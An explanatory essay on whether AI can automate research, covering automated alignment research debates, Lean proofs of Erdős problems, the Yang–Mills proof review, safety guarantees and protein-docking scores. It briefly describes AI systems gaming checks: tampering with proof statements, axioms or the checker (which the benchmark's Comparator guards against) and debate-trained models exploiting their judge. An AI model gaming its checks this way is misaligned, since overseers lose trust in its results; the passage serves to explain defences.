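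People also have to survive a test to correct the mistakes it reveals. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes some tasks as "unsafe to verify". Safer feedback is often a less direct measure of what people care about. A drug company can safely test a compound on cells in a dish, but the results may not predict its effect on patients. Testing it on patients is more informative, but could kill them.

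For many commercial tasks, developers can move from safe tests to more direct ones. They can reward an AI system for profits in a simulated trading account, then for profits in a real one, and then for raising the value of a company. The financial and legal risks increase, but each stage provides useful feedback. Even a vague task, such as writing a good document about a company's culture, may eventually affect profits.

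The most direct test of alignment research would be to release a misaligned system more capable than people and observe the catastrophe it causes. A safe alternative is to ask human reviewers whether the research looks good, but this relies on the same human judgement that is in doubt.

Leike expects progress to be gradual enough for developers to learn from weaker systems and adjust their safeguards with each new model. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that people only need to build an AI researcher about as good as they are and trustworthy enough to take over the problem of aligning vastly superhuman systems. Human researchers could still read and understand its work.

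Irving is less confident that lessons from weaker systems will hold once AI surpasses its supervisors. He compares the problem to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns moves that exploit that opponent's weaknesses, then loses badly to a stronger player. A human judge whose ability stays the same while the AI improves is like the fixed opponent.

### Whether judgement is a small part of the work

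Leike's other reply is that researchers spend little of their time exercising research taste, and that filtering and replicating findings can make up for a lack of it. Developers might also collect examples of good taste and train models on them.

Replication protects against chance results, but not against a mistake in the experiment's design. If a file name reveals a test's purpose, running the test 100 times will produce the same misleading result each time. Another team designing its own test might avoid the mistake, but 100 copies of one model are less likely to.

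Filtering requires some judgement too. *rTaste* (2026) asked AI research agents to propose five inexpensive experiments and choose one. It found no evidence that the experiment they chose was better than the first one they listed. This counts against letting current agents filter their own ideas before running experiments, but Leike proposes filtering the findings afterwards, when more information is available.

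Some evidence suggests that models can learn to predict which research ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models without special training did no better than chance at choosing which of two ideas would score higher on a set of benchmarks, but a trained system chose correctly 63.6% of the time. This supports Leike's suggestion in cases where experiments can provide the right answers for training, but gives less reason for optimism about ideas whose success nobody can measure safely.

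In *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Bowkis's co-author Jacob Pfau objects that judgement cannot be separated from the rest of research and checked on its own. An AI system writing code for an experiment decides how to organise the code, what to plot and which patterns to report. Each decision takes little time, but there are too many for people to check them all.

Defenders of automation reply that most of these decisions matter little. Suppose a project includes 200 small decisions and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is 87%. If only four of the decisions can change the conclusion, the chance that at least one of those is wrong is about 4%. But if many projects use the same model, they may all repeat the same mistake.

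Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and suggests automating that first and using the results to help automate more conceptual work. Irving and Pfau have since left the institute to help found Resolution, a non-profit that is investing heavily in automated alignment research. It plans to combine theory with experiments so that each can expose false progress in the other. This should help if proofs and experiments fail for different reasons, but Resolution acknowledges that its proofs will concern simplified models and that mistakes of taste may still be very hard to catch.

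### Evidence that would favour each side

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing non-experts on tasks that they find hard to judge but experts find easy. Leike's plan would look more promising if non-experts with AI assistance reached the experts' verdicts, even when errors in the evidence were related. A finding that assistance made them more confident but no more accurate would support the sceptics. Pfau lists an early update on training models through debate, which reports higher accuracy but also that models learned to exploit the judge.

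Researchers could also give AI systems the records of projects that finished after the systems' training data ends, and check whether the systems reach conclusions that later work confirmed. They could test how well the systems combine evidence by asking them to predict groups of related events. Systems that gave accurate probabilities for each event but were overconfident about several happening together would have the weakness that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

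Separate teams could test Pfau's objection by repeating a sample of automated projects with their own methods and tracing any change in the conclusions to the decision that caused it. If a few major choices caused most of the changes, people could concentrate on checking those, as Leike hopes. That would not be enough if most of the changes came from routine decisions about code, plots and data.

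All these tests use questions whose answers someone can eventually establish, so good results would not show whether the same methods work on questions that nobody can check. Repeated failure on these easier questions, however, would be strong evidence against relying on the methods for the harder ones.

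## Whether a formal statement captures the intended problem

Full specification should work best in mathematics. A program can check every line of a proof, and mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a step is valid, so unreliable judges are less of a worry than in safety research. But a program can check a proof only against a written statement, and someone has to check that the statement expresses the problem people care about.

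### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is the proof checker that OpenAI and Anthropic used for their 3-SAT results. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows mechanically from the definitions and the stated hypotheses. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper with a formal proof of its main theorem, describes this as a test of whether the argument follows from its assumptions. A Lean command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, and most proofs use only three standard ones.

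*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematical discovery with AI, explains that someone writing a proof in Lean can put the word "sorry" in place of an unfinished step and carry on. The list of axioms the proof depends on reveals any such gap. A complete proof that passes these checks is as certain as anything in mathematics, because the only software people have to trust is Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking.

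The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0 unless the author chooses a number system with negative numbers. This makes the seemingly obvious statement "a − b + b = a" false when a is 3 and b is 5, because 3 − 5 gives 0 and adding 5 gives 5. A statement can also be provable merely because nothing satisfies its hypothesis. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

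Teams that formalise important results therefore check the statement separately from the proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI systems translated a long proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean. An author of the original proof and the project team then read the main theorem and every definition it depends on, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended hypotheses. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a similar project for a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, which kept the statements in separate files so that reviewers could judge them without reading the proofs. When a reviewer found a mistake in a shared statement, the project corrected the statement and repeated the reviews that depended on it.

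### Correct answers to the wrong questions

The largest published count of this kind of error is in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a study of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects on a website. In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, the 700 problems that the site then listed as open.

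Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose and used an AI verifier to discard the weaker ones. Human mathematicians graded the rest.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed answers | 137 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Technically correct answers to the intended question | 13 |

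Twelve answers were too ambiguous for people to mark, in some cases because the question was open-ended. The AI verifier wrongly accepted the 137 flawed answers, and a formal proof checker would have caught errors of that kind. But it would have accepted the other 50 failures, because those answers correctly solved a problem that Erdős did not mean to ask. These 50 answers made up 79% of the technically correct ones.

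Most of the 50 had a mundane cause. Bloom's website explains its conventions, but the team had not given them to Aletheia, so it often picked another valid meaning of a technical term. For example, a "convolution" combines two functions by adding up products over pairs of numbers. Depending on the kind of convolution, the pairs either add up to a given number (for 6, pairs such as 2 and 4) or multiply to it (for 6, pairs such as 2 and 3). In other cases the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy.

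In Majumdar's terms, the missing information mostly existed, and a better request would have included it. The study is therefore strong evidence that people underestimate how much a short question leaves unstated, but only weak evidence that mathematical goals are hard to specify. Feng and colleagues found it easier to check whether an answer was correct than to decide whether it addressed the intended problem or whether somebody had already published it.

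A system that tries every problem will solve the accidentally easy ones first, so the 79% does not mean that most of the problems were badly stated. Suppose that 5% of 700 problems contain a mistake that makes them easier, and that an AI system solves 60% of those but only 1% of the others. It will solve 21 flawed problems and about 7 sound ones, so about three-quarters of its solutions will answer the wrong question. If the system improves until it solves 20% of the sound problems, it will solve 133 of them, and that share will fall to 14%. Flawed statements are therefore most misleading when a system is just beginning to solve problems in a field.

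Of the 13 remaining answers, five pointed to solutions already in the literature, and three repeated published solutions that Aletheia had apparently found independently. The other five seemed to be new, but three of them solved only part of a problem, and the team's experts judged that none of the five would have merited a research paper alone. The team had counted nine new solutions before it searched the literature thoroughly.

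### Two problems that Erdős misstated

Even a careful reader of Erdős 75 would have been misled. The problem concerns infinite networks of points, some of them joined by lines. The chromatic number of a network is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. Erdős asked whether a network could have chromatic number ℵ₁, an infinity larger than that of the whole numbers, even though every large finite part of it contains many points with no lines between them. For a part with n points, "many" means more than n^(1−ε), however small the positive number ε is.

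Aletheia correctly answered yes, using a theorem published in 2020. Another Google model worked on a stronger version, also posed by Erdős, in which the unconnected points must make up at least a fixed fraction of the n points. After people repaired one step, its proof showed that this fraction can be a quarter.

Outside experts then told the team that this was not the intended problem. Erdős had meant the whole network to contain only ℵ₁ points, but the published question omitted that condition. The network in the model's proof has 2^ℵ₁ points, which is always more than ℵ₁.

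Bloom had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated it, so comparing the website with its source would not have revealed the mistake. Erdős stated the question correctly in a 1982 paper and in another paper from 1995. Someone had to know the subject well enough to see which version made sense.

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal statement of Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. The result became public before anyone had settled whether the statement matched the intended problem. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion Nguyễn (2025) opened on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and Aristotle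 had solved the easier one.

The problem starts with a set of bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Here they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Erdős asked whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different powers of these bases. The easier version lets each base contribute its zeroth power, which is 1, and a short argument then settles it:

1. Write all the powers in increasing order, and let x be any power after the initial 1s.
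2. The powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Adding these totals for all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions add up to at least 1.
4. Each power is therefore at most one more than the sum of the smaller ones, so the sums never skip a number.

The harder version starts from higher powers. Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9, so no sum equals 5 or 6. We cannot tell from the argument above whether such gaps eventually stop.

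Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind and misstated it in two obscure collections, though he noted that the original 1996 paper did not mention the easy argument either. A proof checker could not determine which version Erdős intended.

### A benchmark with fixed statements

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, built a benchmark that guards against many of these problems (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). They chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and fixed a Lean statement for each. An AI system has to prove or disprove the conjecture.

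This covers far more of mathematics than benchmarks whose answers are objects a program can test, such as a packing or a faster way to multiply matrices, because most open problems require a proof of a general claim. It also means nobody has to know in advance whether a conjecture is true. GPT-6 Astra eventually resolved five of the conjectures, two of which were false.

An AI system could try to make its task easier by changing the statement slightly, redefining a word such as "prime" so that the conjecture becomes trivial, adding the conclusion as an axiom, or tampering with the software that checks the proof. The benchmark uses a program called Comparator to prevent this. Comparator keeps its own copy of the statement and requires the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, to be identical to that copy. It allows only the three standard axioms, and it rechecks the whole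 proof with Lean's kernel on a machine that the AI system cannot reach.

These precautions protect the statement once people have chosen it. Bloom still had to make several decisions that Comparator could not:

- **Which problems matter.** Bloom selected the conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and describes this as a very personal and subjective judgement. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his.
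- **Whether the Lean statements are faithful.** Fifty came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them against the original problem.
- **Which question an ambiguous problem asks.** Where Erdős's wording allowed several questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest.

An earlier experiment shows how much can depend on the last of these. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count nine formal statements from seven problems, and say the agent unambiguously resolved four of those problems. One of the others, Erdős 741, asks about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. That share may keep fluctuating as one counts higher,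 so a mathematician can use its upper limit or its lower limit, or consider only sets whose share settles on one value. The answer depends on which definition is used. The agent disproved the claim for sets whose share settles and proved it for the upper limit, while the version with the lower limit is still open.

On the benchmark, each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone. Many of these came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Machines could evidently solve some of these problems once someone had stated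 them well.

### The Yang–Mills review

Erdős's problems mostly use simple definitions. Physics problems are harder to state formally because they may need definitions that nobody has yet written in Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* jokes that a Lean user defining a quantum field theory would still have to write "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof or definition.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it successfully for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. One of the Millennium Prize problems requires such a proof and also a proof that the theory has a "mass gap". The mass gap is still unproved. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI described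 its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them.

For Yang–Mills theory, the experts were a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had written a description of the problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Edward Witten. The committee spent weeks on the proof even though it came with a version in Lean. In its second statement, on 3 November, the committee explained that it was comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

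The fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports the outcome. A computer could check whether the formal proof was valid, so the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests of its own, which the submission passed.

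In an extreme case, a theorem that a theory exists can be proved using the wrong theory. Physicists have lists of axioms that any reasonable quantum field theory should satisfy. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, March 2026) gives a Lean proof that the free field, a theory whose particles never interact, satisfies one such list in four dimensions. A theorem stating only that some four-dimensional theory satisfies those axioms would therefore be true, but it would not be about Yang–Mills theory, whose particles do interact. The statement also has to identify Yang–Mills theory, and choosing conditions that do this takes knowledge of physics.

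The committee made two other decisions that no proof checker could have made. It found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it built on. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) notes in a footnote that OpenAI's construction relies in part on the work of Tadeusz Balaban, who had made progress on the four-dimensional theory in the 1980s. The committee also had to decide whether to withhold the proofs during its review. It withheld them at first, then released the remaining material and called for physicists to agree on a policy.

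The committee's experience supports both sides of the argument about specification. OpenAI's first formal statement fell short even though experts had discussed the problem for decades. The experts needed judgement to find what was missing, but they could then write it down formally and have a computer check the proof.

Readers of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, also needed to look closely at the statement being proved. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the proof describes a fluid whose smooth motion breaks down in a finite time while a smooth external force acts on it. Whether this can happen without such a force is a separate question. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observed that the claim in the published proof was narrower than the one in the announcement.

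### Proofs that nobody understands yet

Some mathematicians object that a valid proof of the right theorem is only part of what they want. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), Geordie Williamson describes mathematics as a conversation lasting thousands of years in which people slowly digest one another's ideas, so a proof that no one has read is not yet part of it.

The objection was loudest after OpenAI's release of 6 October. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) rejected the claim that the release advanced the subject, and urged mathematicians to return to a science centred on human understanding. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who proved a weaker form of one of OpenAI's results in 2016, was more welcoming in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He presumes that the proof is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, and he is pleased that it begins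 where his own paper stopped. But he expects to need time to digest it, and he found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning interesting but opaque.

A formal statement can also leave out the most useful part of a proof. Erdős 74 concerns networks in which every finite part with n points can be made two-colourable by deleting at most f(n) lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could need infinitely many colours however slowly f grew. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for some slowly growing f, three colours always suffice. The Lean theorem establishes only that such an f exists. Bloom read the argument and found that it seems to work when f grows at about the rate of log n / log log n, which gives mathematicians a much better idea of how fast f must grow before a network can need infinitely many colours.

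Supporters of automated mathematics can reply that understanding often follows a proof. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and within weeks mathematicians had substantially improved on the result and used related techniques on other important problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős problems in his spare time, told the magazine that he tries to simplify and generalise the ideas AI gives him.

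That process depends on people having the time and interest. Bloom described a growing number of 100- to 200-page papers that AI systems have written and checked and that no person will read. The mathematician Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because AI can solve them. Verification guarantees that the results in an unread paper are true if its formal statements match the intended problems, but it doesn't give people a reason to read the paper.

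A formal statement can also omit the requirement that a proof help mathematicians understand the result. One extra clause supplies the missing condition in Erdős 75, but nobody has a formal definition of an illuminating explanation, and mathematicians may disagree about which proofs provide one. Adamczewski and Bloom had a smaller version of this difficulty when they tried to count how many of GPT-6 Astra's repeated proofs were really different. They grouped six disproofs of Erdős 74 into three arguments, but called the distinction subtle and subjective.

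### Proven guarantees for AI systems

Some AI safety researchers want to prove theorems about what AI systems will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a less than one in a million chance per year of an unacceptable effect.

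For an AI system that controls the traffic lights at a crossroads, the specification could require that the lights never show green in both directions, and the world model could state that every light changes within a tenth of a second of a command. A proof might then show that no sequence of commands from the system leads to green in both directions. If a faulty lamp takes five seconds to change, the proof is still valid, but the guarantee does not apply to that crossroads.

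People have to judge whether a formal safety condition is the right one, as they do with a statement proved in Lean. Misstating a conjecture results in a true theorem that few people want, but a dangerous machine can be certified as safe if its safety condition is misstated.

Many critics doubt that harm can be defined formally. A surgeon cuts a patient open to help, and a new shop takes customers from an old one without wronging its owner. Philosophers and computer scientists have nonetheless proposed exact definitions. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, defines harm roughly as causing someone an outcome worse than a default. A program could apply this definition if it had a model of causes, a measure of how good each outcome is for the person, and the default. But the definition leaves the choice of default to whoever uses it. If a doctor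 decides not to treat a patient, for example, whether that is harm depends on whether the default is treatment.

Supporters reply that a guarantee does not have to cover every harm or rest on a complete account of human values. Engineers can start with narrow conditions that most people would accept, such as keeping a reactor below a certain temperature, and add others later. If they are unsure which of several specifications is right, they can require the system to satisfy all of them. They can also write cautious specifications that forbid some harmless actions, though this makes the system less useful.

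This reply is convincing for machines with a limited range of action. The operating system kernel seL4 has had a proof of correctness since 2009, which rules out whole classes of programming error. But the proof assumes that the processor behaves as its model describes. In 2018 researchers revealed that many processors leak secrets through how long operations take, a danger seL4's proofs did not cover. A general-purpose AI system that can write to strangers, spend money and design experiments would need a world model that includes people, markets and biology. A narrower specification would leave more of the system's effects on them unconstrained.

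In 2024, writing long formal proofs was a serious obstacle, and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme, led by Dalrymple, to develop the tools. AI systems now write Lean proofs of major theorems, so the verifier looks like the most achievable of the three parts. There has been no comparable success with world models or specifications. Yang–Mills theory has precise equations, yet the committee needed several weeks to make sure that a formal statement described it. No such equations exist for a society. Nobody has yet produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI system.

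### Measuring how often statements are wrong

The disagreement would be easier to settle if researchers knew how often automatic translations into Lean differ from the intended problem. Aletheia's 50 wrong questions do not give that rate, because they come from a selected group of successes and from answers in ordinary prose rather than Lean.

Researchers can test reviewers by taking formal statements that experts agree on, removing a hypothesis from some or weakening a conclusion, and counting how many of the changes the reviewers notice. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) is a benchmark for reviews that compare Lean projects with their intended meaning. Natural errors may be subtler than deliberate changes (the same concern applies to Leike's planted flaws), so researchers would also need samples of translations that experts have checked from scratch.

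An unexpectedly easy proof is another sign that a formal statement may not capture the intended problem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates the main theorems of a leading journal into Lean and uses AI reviewers to look for subtle errors. The reviewers are told that a simple proof or disproof is welcome, since a theorem that needed a long paper should not have one. This check would have raised suspicion about Erdős 124, but it would help less with the first Yang–Mills theorem, which was only slightly too weak and still very hard to prove.

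Mathematics also allows an exact version of Bercovich's two-expert test. Two teams could independently translate the same problem into a formal statement, and a computer could then try to prove that each statement implies the other. If it found a case where the statements differ, the teams would know what they had to decide. The test would miss mistakes that both teams copied from the same source, such as Erdős's 1995 paper.

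The most important error rate is the share of flawed statements among the problems that machines solve. In the earlier example, a system solves 60% of flawed problems and 1% of sound ones. For at least 90% of its solutions to answer the right question, no more than about one statement in 540 could be flawed. An automatic translator that experts found to be 99% accurate would not be good enough for that system, though it might be for one that solved many of the sound problems.

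Researchers could test safety guarantees against past accidents. They could give engineers a system's design but not its history, ask them to write a world model and a specification, and count how many of the real accidents those documents would have allowed. If the engineers missed few accidents in simple machines but many in systems that deal with people, that would show the limits of the approach. A low count in both would be the best evidence so far that people can define harm well enough for a proof of safety to be useful.

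## Whether a prediction score captures what scientists need

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and people have to check that statement. Prediction seems to avoid this step because a program can compare a research group's forecast with the measured result. In a blind test, forecasters can't copy the result because they haven't seen it.

A prediction program needs a score to optimise, and people choose which differences between prediction and measurement the score counts. Protein structure prediction is the best-known case, because programs went from poor to nearly perfect scores within a few years.

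### The CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape strongly influences what the protein does, and measuring it can take years. Predicting the shape meets Hassabis's conditions for AI, with about 10^300 possible shapes for a typical protein and some 170,000 measured structures to learn from.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested predictions every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes how the organisers keep the test blind. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have measured, or will soon measure, but have not published. The organisers release only the residue sequences, research groups submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements.

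The main score is GDT_TS, defined in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*. A program lays the prediction over the measured structure and calculates the percentage of alpha carbons, one atom in each residue, that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages, so 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% give 83.75.

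The score is designed to ignore some differences. A residue 9 Å out of place counts the same as one 90 Å out, so one loose end of the chain cannot ruin the score of an otherwise good prediction. An error of 0.9 Å does not lower the score. A stricter version, GDT_HA, uses cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If 30% of the residues in the example are within 0.5 Å, its GDT_HA is 66.25.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin, and the median score of the best predictions passed 90. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024. They think that most predictions of single proteins now agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. In 2024 an assessor used predictions to suggest corrections to three of the measured structures.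 A further rise in GDT_TS would therefore be weak evidence of better predictions for single proteins, because the remaining differences may be errors in the measured structures.

Other structures are harder to predict. More than 30% of the protein complexes in the 2024 contest were highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. CASP's organisers concluded that performance had plateaued, and devoted the 2026 contest to areas where deep learning had not yet succeeded, such as antibodies bound to their targets, drug molecules and RNA. At the end of November, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several categories. Its system runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. Winning a category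 shows that the team beat its rivals, but not how close it came to experimental accuracy.

### Poses that could not exist

A drug designer also wants to know a small molecule's pose, the position and shape it takes when it binds to a protein. The usual score is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared distance between each atom's predicted and measured positions. Researchers commonly count a prediction with an RMSD of 2 Å or less as a success.

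Suppose a molecule has 25 atoms, and a prediction places 24 of them exactly right and the last one 5 Å from its true position. The RMSD is √(25/25), or 1 Å, which passes easily. But a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long, so the misplaced atom is too far from its neighbours to be bonded to them.

Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, tested how often this kind of thing happened. They gave seven programs known pairs of proteins and molecules and asked for the pose. Five programs used deep learning, and two, Gold and AutoDock Vina, were older programs that search for a good fit using rules from chemistry and physics. Each pose then went through a series of checks:

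- **Chemistry:** the molecule still has the right atoms, bonds and left- or right-handed arrangement.
- **Shape:** bond lengths and angles are within 25% of accepted limits, rings that should be flat are flat to within 0.25 Å, and the molecule's energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 relaxed versions of it.
- **Surroundings:** no atom is too close to the protein, and less than 7.5% of the molecule's volume overlaps with it.

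The table gives results for five of the programs on 85 well-known test cases.

| Program | Type | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and physically valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | Deep learning | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | Classical | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | Deep learning | 59% | 5.9% |
| AutoDock Vina | Classical | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | Deep learning | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock ranked first when poses were scored only on distance, but third when they also had to be physically possible. The deep-learning programs had also trained on many of these cases. On 308 newer cases that none of these programs had trained on, DiffDock produced a valid pose within 2 Å for only 12%, compared with 58% for AutoDock Vina and 55% for Gold.

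Distance was a reasonable score for the older programs because their search rules already kept most poses realistic. These rules let a molecule turn only around bonds that can rotate, and penalise it for colliding with the protein. The score didn't need to include those requirements until developers built programs that could violate them. Similarly, "win the game" is an incomplete objective for a machine that can act beyond the chessboard.

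### Putting the physics back

Once researchers had noticed the missing requirements, they could address them. Buttenschoen and colleagues moved the atoms in the finished poses to reduce the energy, which repaired many of the poses, though DiffDock still did worse than the classical programs. Developers have since added physical penalties to the process that generates poses. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues, 2026) compares several recent co-folding models on 196 complexes. These models predict the protein's shape and the molecule's pose together.

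| Model | Physically valid | Valid and within 2 Å | Contacts reproduced (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 66.3% | 53.5% | 76.1 |
| Boltz-2 | 67.9% | 50.1% | 74.3 |
| Boltz-1x | 93.7% | 62.2% | 71.3 |
| Pearl | 96.7% | 67.8% | 73.0 |

Which model looks best still depends on the choice of score. Boltz-1x, which uses physical penalties to steer its predictions, beats AlphaFold 3 on validity and on the combined score. But AlphaFold 3 is better at reproducing the contacts between protein and molecule, which matter to a chemist who wants to strengthen them. The table doesn't show that steering damages contacts, because the models differ in too many other ways.

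The physical checks can be wrong. Scarpellini and colleagues found that PoseBusters sometimes rejects a molecule correctly bound to a metal ion because it treats the ion as a neutral atom and flags a collision. They also found bonds that were not flat when they should have been, a fault their reward carried over from Boltz-1x. The list of checks keeps growing. *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) uses a version with 22 tests, including one for rings that are flat when they should be puckered, which the 2023 list lacked. Six of the tests passed automatically in that experiment because they check for collisions with water and other small molecules that the researchers had removed from the files.

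Deep learning now beats the classical programs on several tests. *SigmaDock* (2025) reports the first deep-learning method to beat them on the PoseBusters cases when trained only on the intended data. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three co-folding models on molecules that bind to an enzyme from the COVID-19 virus. The models placed 90% to 92% of 489 molecules in the right area, compared with 80% for a classical program. The researchers left out 68 other structures because the measurements were too faint to show where part of the molecule was, so even the experimental data did not provide a complete answer.

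A model that predicts well for new molecules on one familiar enzyme may not do so on unfamiliar enzymes. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 2,600 complexes published after their training data ended, and found that they largely reproduced poses they had memorised. A designer looking for a new kind of drug needs accurate predictions in the cases where memorisation helps least.

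### From a structure to a drug

Even a valid pose may not be accurate enough to use. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that computational researchers count a pose within 2.5 Å as a success in this part of CASP, while a chemist choosing the next compound to make would probably want 1 Å. AlphaFold 3's median error in 2024 was just over 1 Å, so about half of its poses met the chemist's standard. A program can apply either threshold, but someone who knows how chemists use the poses has to choose it.

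Designers also want to know how strongly a molecule binds. In 2024 CASP asked groups to rank compounds by binding strength, and the best result had a Kendall's tau of 0.42. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 71% of pairs were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings did not improve when the organisers provided the measured structures and asked again, so even a perfect structure would not have been enough for these methods. A molecule that binds strongly may still be poisonous, break down before it reaches its target or cost too much to make.

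Proteins also change shape, but AlphaFold 2 predicted a "static snapshot", a limitation acknowledged in Hassabis and Manyika's conversation. CASP's 2024 contest had ten targets with more than one distinct shape. The assessors counted five partial successes, but a group accurately predicted a previously unseen shape in only one of them.

Researchers are building models of how biomolecules move, such as *BioEmu2* (2026). Its structure tests score each model on the best of five predictions, which the testers pick by comparing all five with the known structure. That is a fair way to compare what models can produce, but a chemist who has five predictions and no known structure has to decide which one to trust.

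In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), including PoseBusters co-creator Charlotte Deane, analysed seven co-folding models, with 25 predictions for each complex. Their main tests count a pose as correct only if it is close to the measured one, reproduces its contacts and passes the physical checks. In 6.2% of cases, none of the 25 poses was physically valid.

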